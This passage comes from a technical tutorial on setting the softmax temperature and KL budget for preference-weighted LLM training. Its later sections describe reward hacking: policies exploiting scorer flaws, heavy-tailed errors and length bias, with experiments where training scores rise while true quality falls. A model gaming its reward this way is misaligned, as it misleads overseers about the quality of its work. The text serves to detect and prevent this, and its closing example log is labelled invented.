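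Let p_i be the old model's probability of candidate i, rescaled over the group, and let ε be the budget in nats. The task is to maximise the expected score over distributions q with KL(q ‖ p) ≤ ε. The solution is the usual target, proportional to p_i exp(s_i/τ), and the right τ minimises

g(τ) = τε + τ log Σ p_i exp(s_i/τ)

The slope of g is ε minus the target's KL divergence from p. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the divergence equals the budget ε. The divergence falls as τ rises, so bisection can find τ here too.

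If the four candidates are equally probable under the old model, the divergence is 0.66 nats at τ = 1 and 0.12 at τ = 4. Limiting the divergence to 0.5 nats gives τ = 1.39. For comparison, ruling out two of four equally probable candidates produces a divergence of 0.69 nats. If the worse answers are more probable under the old model, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the same limit gives τ = 1.89, because moving probability to the good answers now increases the divergence more.

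The budget can apply to each prompt or to the average over a batch. For a batch that contains the group above with equal old probabilities and the narrower group with scores from 5.2 to 5.8, a budget for each prompt gives τ = 1.39 for the first group and 0.139 for the second. A single τ of 0.58 also gives an average of 0.5 nats, but the wide group's target then departs from the old probabilities by 0.93 nats and the narrow group's by only 0.07. The shared τ allows more departure where it raises the expected score most.

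Some groups stay below their KL budget at any temperature. If the old model gives eight answers equal probability and seven are correct, moving all the weight to the correct ones produces a KL divergence of only 0.13 nats from the old model. The procedure then lowers τ toward zero, which does no harm unless the checker is wrong.

The budget limits only the target. One gradient step may move the model just part of the way there, and it can also change the model's probabilities for responses outside the group, so the divergence between the old and new models is worth measuring after an update.

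### When the procedures disagree

The table compares the results for the two groups, with equal old probabilities and a separate KL budget for each prompt:

| Basis for τ | Aim | Scores 8, 7, 5, 2 | Scores 5.8, 5.7, 5.5, 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point wins 65% | Apply a judgement about score gaps | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Human comparisons | Match people's preferences | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| Effective sample size of 2 | Share the signal among candidates | 1.27 | 0.127 |
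| KL budget of 0.5 nats | Limit the size of an update | 1.39 | 0.139 |

The values of τ for the wide group are fairly close, partly because of the targets used in the example. For the narrow group, they differ by a factor of up to 20. Chosen odds and human comparisons give τ in score points, so a group with close scores keeps nearly equal weights. Setting τ for each prompt from an effective sample size or a KL budget makes the weights equally sharp in both groups, regardless of the score units. That is reasonable only if the scorer compresses its scores on the narrow group's prompt.

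Even in the wide group, the τ that matches human preferences is not necessarily the best for training. At τ = 2.63, the target differs from the old model by only 0.23 nats. Someone with a limit of 0.5 nats can use a lower τ, but the weights will then overstate how often people prefer the best answer.

When the weights must represent preferences, τ is best fitted to comparisons, because none of the other procedures tests whether they do. For training on the model's own samples, a KL budget for the whole batch is a better way to set τ, because it controls the size of each update and still allows nearly equal weights in groups whose scores are close. When there are no comparisons, choosing the odds that a given score gap should produce is a sensible start. The effective sample size is more useful as a warning than as a target. If its batch average is close to 1, τ is too low for graded scores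 to matter, but forcing every group to the same value magnifies noise.

### Published sweeps

Most researchers simply try several values. Their best settings are hard to compare, because the scores have different units:

| Method | Scores | τ tried | Best or default |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAML, speech | Minus the number of edits | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.9 |
| RAML, translation | Minus the number of substitutions | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.85 |
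| InfoNCA | Ratings from 0 to 10 | 0.01 to 3.33 | 0.01 (default) |
| TPO | Standardised | 0.25 to 4 | 0.5 (default 1) |
| GFlowRL | Standardised | 0.067 to 1 | 0.125 |

The clearest optimum comes from reward augmented maximum likelihood (RAML). On speech recognition, Norouzi and colleagues found error rates, averaged over four runs at each temperature, of 21.7 per cent at τ = 0.6, 20.2 at 0.75, 19.9 at 0.9 and 20.4 at 1.0. The runs at τ = 0.9 ranged from 19.5 to 20.6 per cent, so the experiment can't distinguish between values from 0.8 to 0.95. On translation, the average BLEU score rose from 36.6 at τ = 0.75 to 36.9 at 0.85 and fell back to 36.6 at 0.95.

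These values of τ may not carry over to other code. According to the paper, more than 60 per cent of targets with 20 speech sounds remain unchanged at τ = 0.6. But with its vocabulary of 61 sounds, the paper's counting formula gives about 2,500 outputs that are one edit away from such a target. Each would have exp(−1/0.6), or 19 per cent, of the correct output's weight, which would leave the correct output with less than 1 per cent of the total. The experiments must therefore have scaled the distances or the counts in a way that the formula omits. Matching the share of unchanged targets is a more reliable way to reproduce the result than copying τ.

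Ma and colleagues' analysis of RAML shows that a softmax of expected rewards has the same most probable output at every positive τ. But RAML learns an average of softmax weights, and the most probable output under that average can change with τ. In the earlier example, two raters gave A one point more than B and a third gave A five points less. A's average weight is 0.59 at τ = 0.5 but 0.44 at τ = 2, so raising τ changes the winner from A, which most raters preferred, to B, which has the higher average score.

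For InfoNCA, Chen and colleagues tried five values of τ (0.01, 0.1, 0.33, 1 and 3.33) and eight values of β from 0.0003 to 1. MT-bench scores depended more on β than on τ, perhaps partly because the β values covered a wider range. The largest β was about 3,300 times the smallest, while the largest τ was 333 times the smallest. NCA was less sensitive than InfoNCA to changes in either parameter.

The two lowest values of τ, 0.01 and 0.1, produce almost identical labels. When two responses' ratings differ by one point, the higher-rated one gets a label of more than 99.99 per cent at both settings, compared with 95 per cent at 0.33, 73 per cent at 1 and 57 per cent at 3.33. Similar results at 0.01 and 0.1 would therefore not show how graded labels perform. The main experiments used τ = 0.01, so InfoNCA's gains over DPO are weak evidence for graded weights.

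Kaddour varied τ for TPO on a small synthetic task in which a model copies a ten-token sequence in reverse, with eight candidates per group and ten runs per setting:

| τ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to 1% error | 72 | 67 | 96 | 141 | 260 |
| Final error | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

A high τ slowed learning but did not clearly raise the final error, as expected if τ sets the size of each round's step. Raising τ eightfold, from 0.5 to 4, made training take about four times as long, so the slowdown was less than proportional.

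Kaddour concludes that the default of 1 is robust, and cites a similar finding for two other methods on handwritten digits and simulated control tasks. The ordering of the lower values is less certain. In the paper's main results, τ = 1 took only 55 steps on what appears to be the same task, so the difference between 67 and 96 steps could be noise. The task's scorer is also always right, which makes a low τ carry little risk, so the sweep can't show what happens with a reward model that makes mistakes.

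FlowRL and GFlowRL, two related methods, both multiply standardised scores by an inverse temperature, but the best value on mathematics differed between them. Zhu and colleagues got their best result for FlowRL at 15 (τ = 0.067). When Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GFlowRL for 100 steps, 15 gave the lowest average accuracy of the five values tested, at 36.4 per cent. Values of 1, 5, 8 and 10 gave 37.9, 37.2, 38.2 and 37.7 per cent.

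Liu and colleagues describe these results as an inverted U that stays within 0.5 points of the best value from 1 to 10, but they report accuracy at 5 that is one point below the best and lower than at 1. The differences up to 10 are probably noise. Both methods divide log-probabilities by response length, so training never gets near its optimum, which may be why a tenfold change had so little effect.

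Diversity may be a better measure than accuracy for this kind of sweep, since a higher τ should mainly preserve variety. At its default inverse temperature of 8, GFlowRL scored 3.93 for diversity, compared with 2.64 for FlowRL. The softer target could be one reason, but the two methods also estimate the normaliser differently. Repeating the diversity test at each temperature would separate the two explanations.

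### Schedules and adaptive temperatures

A schedule changes τ during training, and its effect depends on whether the model learns from fixed data or from its own new samples. With a fixed dataset and a loss such as InfoNCA, the optimum depends only on the current τ, so a run that ends at τ = 0.5 moves toward the same final policy whether it began at 4 or at 0.5. Earlier values still affect the path training takes.

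With new samples in every round, the effects add up. If each round matches its target exactly and the scores stay fixed, the result of Qu and colleagues extends to a changing τ, and each response's probability is multiplied by

exp[score × (1/τ_1 + 1/τ_2 + … + 1/τ_t)]

Fifty rounds at τ = 2 and fifty at τ = 1, in either order, therefore have the same effect as 75 rounds at τ = 1. In practice the order can matter, because a low τ at the start may remove good responses before the model has sampled them often enough to learn from them.

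Adaptive methods set the strength of the update from the data. *β-DPO* (2024) does this for pairs of responses. DPO's labels are already 1 and 0, so the method adjusts the implicit-reward scale β, which has the same effect on the optimum as τ when labels are soft. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the rule:

β_batch = [1 + a(M − M_0)] β_0

Here M is the average gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses in the batch, M_0 is a reference level, β_0 is the starting value, and a sets how strongly β responds to the difference between M and M_0. With β_0 = 0.1 and a = 0.5, β is 0.15 for a batch whose average gap is one unit above M_0 and 0.05 for a batch one unit below. A larger β makes the loss level off after a smaller change in the model's log-ratios, so batches with wide gaps move the model less.

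*β-DPO* compares this rule with ordinary DPO on four mixtures of preference data. Adjusting β once per batch raised the scores by 7 to 20 per cent in relative terms, for example from 29.2 to 34.9 on the mixture where DPO did worst. Adjusting it separately for each pair lowered the score on that mixture to 16.8. The paper attributes this failure to outliers, because a pair with an extreme gap gets an extreme β, which widens the range of gaps further. Averaging over the batch reduces the effect of these outliers.

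The experiment concerns β and pairs, so it doesn't prove that choosing τ for each prompt would fail in the same way. But the risk is similar, because a τ calculated from four or eight noisy scores will be noisy too, and the groups with the least reliable differences can get the sharpest weights.

Wang keeps the reward temperature at 1 and adapts α, which moves the loss between forward and reverse KL. He argues that temperature should control how far the model moves, while α controls whether the model covers all the good responses or concentrates on a few. A second temperature, set to 0.8, divides the log-ratios and limits the movement.

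At the start of a round, α acts much like a temperature. All the log-ratios are zero, so the loss pushes the model towards weights proportional to exp(αu/τ), where u is the standardised score. These are Boltzmann weights at a temperature of τ/α. In a group of eight with one correct answer, Wang's version that keeps the effective sample size at half the group size needs α = 0.58, which is equivalent to raising τ from 1 to 1.7. Another version fixed α at 0.6, so the two treated such groups almost identically, which may be one reason they ended with similar rewards.

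Wang's other schedule sets

α = 0.9 − 0.55 × confidence × improvement

where both factors lie between 0 and 1. Improvement measures recent gains in reward, and confidence is high when the model's distribution over the group is concentrated.

As printed, the algorithm replaces the old model with the current one after every update, so all the log-ratios are zero when it measures confidence. The distribution over the group is then uniform, confidence is zero, and α stays at 0.9. The schedule can work only if the code takes several steps on the same responses. The fact that the schedule performs similarly to the other methods is therefore little evidence about schedules in general.

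Until stronger results appear, a constant τ is the sensible baseline. An adaptive rule should have to beat it at the same measured KL divergence from the starting model, because otherwise an apparent gain may come only from moving further from that model. If τ must adapt, adjusting it once per batch is safer than once per prompt. The adjustment raises τ when the measured divergence exceeds the budget and lowers it when the divergence falls well short.

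## Checking whether the weights can be trusted

The highest-scoring of several candidates often owes part of its lead to a scoring error. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. A low τ puts nearly all the Boltzmann weight on that same response, so the same errors carry over into training.

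An error shared by every candidate does no harm, because it cancels in the softmax. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the harm depends on how the errors relate to the behaviours that training favours.

### How a low temperature magnifies errors

Suppose each score is the sum of true quality q and an error e, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 among the reference model's responses. Multiplying the density of q by exp(q/τ) and normalizing gives another normal distribution with the same variance and a mean of 1/τ. The same happens to e, so the average score rises by 2/τ, but only half of that increase is in true quality. Shifting a normal distribution of variance 1 by m produces a KL divergence of m²/2 nats from the original, so the two shifts together produce a divergence of 1/τ² nats.

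| τ | Rise in score | Rise in true quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

Halving τ doubles both gains and quadruples the divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy within D nats of the reference model can raise quality by more than σ√(2D). A perfect scorer reaches that limit, and the noisy scorer here reaches 71 per cent of it.

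In this example true quality never stops rising, however low τ is. It can fall if the errors are concentrated among bad responses. Suppose the scores are exact, except that one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the scorer and gets a 6 although its true quality is −2:

| τ | Share of flawed responses | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.60 | 0.46 |
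| 1.5 | 4.2% | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.98 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 5.83 | −1.83 |

The score can keep rising after true quality has peaked, which is called over-optimisation. The derivative of average true quality with respect to 1/τ is the covariance between true quality and score among responses from the policy at that τ, so the peak is where this covariance falls to zero. In the first example the covariance is always 1, so true quality keeps rising as τ falls. In the second it reaches zero near τ = 1.3, and sharpening the weights further lowers true quality.

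Khalaf and colleagues use this condition to set the temperature. They collect responses once, rate them with both the ordinary scorer and a better one, and search for the temperature that makes the covariance zero. In a test on 60,000 responses to one prompt, the two scorers' ratings differed only for the top 5 per cent. With about 50 or more candidates, the tuned temperature still gave a true score about 10 per cent higher than best-of-n.

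The search relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. The paper states it for any bounded measure of quality, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose the good responses are those that score between the 30th and 50th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th. Best-of-n then picks a good response 21 per cent of the time at n = 1, 9 per cent at n = 10, 54 per cent at n = 100 and 37 per cent at n = 1,000, which gives two turning points. Testing a range of temperatures is therefore safer than stopping at the first one where the covariance is zero.

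### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and gaining no true quality.

For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ when t is large. Errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in 100 responses raises the average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference model. A policy that produces errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 responses also gains at least 10 points, but its KL divergence is only 0.0024 nats. If the errors are independent of quality, neither policy improves the answers.

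This is because a very high score has a different likely cause when the errors are heavy-tailed. With normal quality and normal errors, a score of 20 most likely comes from a quality of 10 and an error of 10, because two moderately large values are more likely than one extremely large one. With the heavy-tailed error, it most likely comes from a quality of about 0.2 and an error of 19.8. At a score of 100, the most likely quality is only 0.04, so putting more weight on the highest scores does less to favour quality.

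Real reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses with Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best sequence they found 1 per cent of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. But they couldn't search every sequence, and a light-tailed score only suggests that its errors are light-tailed.

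Light-tailed errors are not enough to make the weights trustworthy if the errors depend on quality. The paper describes a scorer that is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for mediocre ones, whose quality lies between −1 and 1. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre responses with large positive errors. The average quality of top-scoring responses tends to 1, not 0 as the paper says, because responses near the upper end of the mediocre range need smaller errors to reach a high score. The gain in quality is still capped, however high the score.

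Bounded scores remove the heavy tail. With the quantile scores of Balashankar and colleagues, which lie between 0 and 1, solving the KL problem at τ = 0.1 can make a response at most about ten times as probable. The flawed responses in the earlier example could then reach only 1 per cent. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a model to imitate best-of-N, which also uses only the ranking of the responses. If ties are negligible, imitating best-of-N is the same as using the log of the quantile as the score, with τ = 1/(N − 1).

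Neither method corrects a wrong ranking. Kwa and colleagues also warn that bounding rewards can create errors when extreme outcomes matter, as in stock trading, where clipping would hide a huge loss.

### What K candidates cannot do

The strongest selection possible within a group is to pick the highest-scoring candidate every time. If the scores never tie, the quantile u of the chosen response has density K u^(K−1). The KL divergence from the reference model is the average log of this density:

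log K − (K − 1)/K

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-K sampling from the original model, log K − (K − 1)/K, gives 0.64 nats for K = 4, 1.20 for K = 8, 1.84 for K = 16 and 3.17 for K = 64. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that the group is unlikely to contain repeats.

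In the normal example, τ = 0.5 requires a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 candidates to reach. Picking the best of 16 raises true quality by 1.25 points instead of the 2 shown in the table. Setting τ = 0.25 would require about 24 million candidates.

*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) gives an approximate formula for the effective temperature of best-of-n when scores are roughly normal. This temperature is about 0.62 standard deviations of the score for 16 candidates and 0.32 for 1,024. Setting τ much lower than this temperature mostly makes the update depend on one noisy score.

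These limits apply to choosing a response from one group. Repeated rounds can exceed them because each round starts from the updated model. Losses that fit log-ratios, such as InfoNCA, can also exceed them by extrapolating from the score gaps, but then the model ends up favouring responses nobody has scored.

Drawing one candidate from the group by its Boltzmann weight, as Jiao and colleagues did, is called *Soft Best-of-n*. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds how far the result is from the ideal policy π*. For scores between 0 and 1,

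KL(π* ‖ soft best-of-K) ≤ (1/K) sinh²(1/(2τ))

With 16 candidates, the bound is 0.017 nats at τ = 1, 0.086 at τ = 0.5, 2.3 at τ = 0.2 and 344 at τ = 0.1, which is too large to be useful. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 nats requires a τ of at least 0.70 for 8 candidates, 0.50 for 16 and 0.30 for 64. Larger groups allow only slightly lower temperatures, because the minimum τ falls with the logarithm of K.

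The paper also claims that no better rate than 1/K is possible in general, but a small calculation contradicts this. With two equally likely answers scored 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the ideal policy picks the better one 73.1 per cent of the time, compared with 67.8 per cent for soft best-of-4 and 70.6 per cent for soft best-of-8. Doubling the group from 4 to 8 cuts the divergence more than fourfold, from 0.0066 to 0.0015 nats. The bound is still valid but can be pessimistic.

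The paper's bound is close to the actual shortfall when good answers are rare. Suppose the reference model succeeds 1 per cent of the time, a checker scores answers 1 or 0, and τ = 0.2. The ideal policy succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Soft best-of-16 succeeds only about 14 per cent of the time, because just 15 per cent of groups of 16 contain a correct answer. Its success rate is therefore 77 per cent below the ideal policy's, close to the bound of 79 per cent.

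Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, repeatedly revises one response instead of using a fixed group. At each step, it cuts the response at a random point, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to the change in score divided by τ. With enough steps, this samples from π* itself. In their tests, QAlign kept improving with more compute, while best-of-n eventually got worse.

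### Experiments on over-optimisation

Researchers usually study over-optimisation by using a stronger "gold" scorer as a proxy for true quality. They train a weaker scorer on preference labels from the gold scorer, optimise against the weaker one, and record both scores.

Aouad and colleagues trained scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and used a 70-billion-parameter scorer as the gold standard. They applied best-of-N and Boltzmann weights to 8,192 responses for each of 128 prompts. The peak gain in gold score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest scorer with noiseless labels, that curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. A curve in log M fitted almost as well with noiseless labels and slightly better with noisy ones.

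More preference data therefore justifies a larger KL budget, but only in proportion to log M. Even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt, the theoretical limit on the gain would rise by less than 40 per cent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The experiments selected among existing responses and did not train a model on them, so a training run may peak at a different divergence.

Three studies from August to October 2026 did train the model. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), between 41 and 66 per cent of the final gain in training score was not matched by a gain in the gold score, which is close to the half in the normal example. The gold score levelled off but did not collapse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on written grading criteria and tested them on a different medical benchmark. The gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while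 the training score climbed to 72 per cent. In a second test, on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an early failure in a legal model trained with GRPO:

| Training step | KL divergence | Training score | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
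| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

A divergence of 0.0073 would be negligible for a whole answer, but many GRPO implementations log an average per token. If this one does, the total is about 2 nats over a 300-token answer, which is the most that best-of-16 can produce. By the end of training, the model's answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, while accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points.

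The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that DPO degrades at high KL divergences in a similar way to reinforcement learning. A moderate temperature helps, at least when choosing among finished responses. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds that when best-of-N over-optimises, some temperature above zero gives better results for the same N.

### Seven checks

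The checks below are ordered from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most. The first three need only the scores, the next three need the model, and the last needs another scorer.

1. **Largest weight.** Average the largest weight in each group. A value near 1 means that training follows one candidate per group, so a single scoring error can decide the update. A value near 1/K means that the scores have almost no influence. Reading 20 or 30 of the top-weighted responses often reveals a flaw in the scorer before any statistic does.

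2. **Effective sample size.** This shows how the rest of the weight is spread. In a group of 16, a largest weight of 0.5 gives an effective sample size of 2 if one other candidate has the remaining half, and 3.75 if all 15 others share it. Look at the whole distribution as well as the average, because an average of 4 can hide many groups at 1 and many at 7.

3. **Groups with no signal.** Count the groups whose scores tie or differ by less than the scorer's own noise. A high share means that the prompts are too easy or too hard, or that the rating scale is too coarse. Leave these groups out of the first two averages, since their equal weights make a sharp τ look moderate.

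4. **KL divergence from the reference model.** Estimate this on responses from the current model, per response and not per token. A rising divergence with no gain on held-out prompts is a reason to stop. A low one doesn't prove that the model is safe from over-optimisation, as the heavy-tailed example shows.

5. **Likelihood of the top response.** On fixed data, track the log-probability of the highest-weighted response in each group. When training uses new samples, track a fixed set of known good answers instead. A steady fall means that probability is leaving the group, which NCA helps to prevent.

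6. **Diversity.** Generate several responses per prompt at a fixed sampling temperature and count the different approaches among the good ones. Counting all responses would be misleading, because variety should fall as mistakes disappear. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a drift towards narrow, repetitive answers under sustained optimisation.

7. **A second scorer not used in training.** Choose one from a different model family and apply it to held-out prompts. A widening gap between the scorers is normal, since even in the first normal example the training score rises twice as fast as quality. The warning signs are a falling second score and a correlation between the two scorers that reaches zero within groups. Agreement is weak evidence if both scorers share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, so some human comparisons are still worth having.

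### A worked diagnosis

The log below is invented. A model trains on its own samples, with eight candidates per prompt weighted by a reward model's raw scores at τ = 0.2. At the start, the scores for each prompt's candidates have a standard deviation of about 1. The second scorer compares the current model with the starting model on 400 held-out prompts.

| | Start | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
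|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training score | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Largest weight | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Effective sample size | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Groups with no signal | 1% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| KL divergence (nats per response) | 0 | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Change in log-probability of known good answers | 0 | +3 | −2 | −14 |
| Different approaches among eight answers | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
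| Win rate according to second scorer | 50% | 58% | 60% | 51% |
| Correlation between scorers within groups | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Average length (words) | 210 | 250 | 340 | 470 |

The symptom is that the training score keeps rising while the second scorer's win rate falls back almost to 50 per cent. With 400 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the fall from 60 to 51 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation between the scorers reaches zero around step 200, just as the win rate stops improving.

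Few groups lack a signal, so ties are not the cause. The weights are very sharp from the start, so nearly every update follows one candidate. They flatten later, and the effective sample size rises from 1.5 to 1.9, but only because the candidates become more alike. The number of different approaches falls over the same period.

The length of the top-weighted responses can suggest an error in the reward model. Suppose someone reads these responses from the first 100 steps and finds that many repeat their conclusions. The top-weighted response is also the longest in 38 per cent of groups, when chance would give 12.5 per cent. This doesn't prove a bias, since longer answers can be better. To test for one, the reader adds a redundant paragraph to 100 answers and scores them again. If most scores rise, the reward model is rewarding length.

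Raising τ to 0.6 would increase the effective sample size to about 3 and make each update less dependent on one error. It would not remove the bias, because τ only sets the step size in repeated training. The model would still learn to write padded answers, but about three times more slowly.

The trainer should therefore fix the score first, either by retraining the reward model on pairs of similar length or by subtracting a length penalty and checking that it doesn't make answers too short. Training should then restart from step 100 or earlier. Compared with the step 100 checkpoint, the one at step 200 has a win rate only 2 points higher, which is within the noise, and a divergence more than three times as large.

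After that, τ = 0.6 and a KL budget of a few nats are reasonable settings for the new run. A test of the repair should compare the old and new reward models in runs that start from the same model and stop at the same divergence. People or a third scorer should judge the final comparison, because the second scorer was used to choose the checkpoint and settings, and its errors may have influenced those choices.
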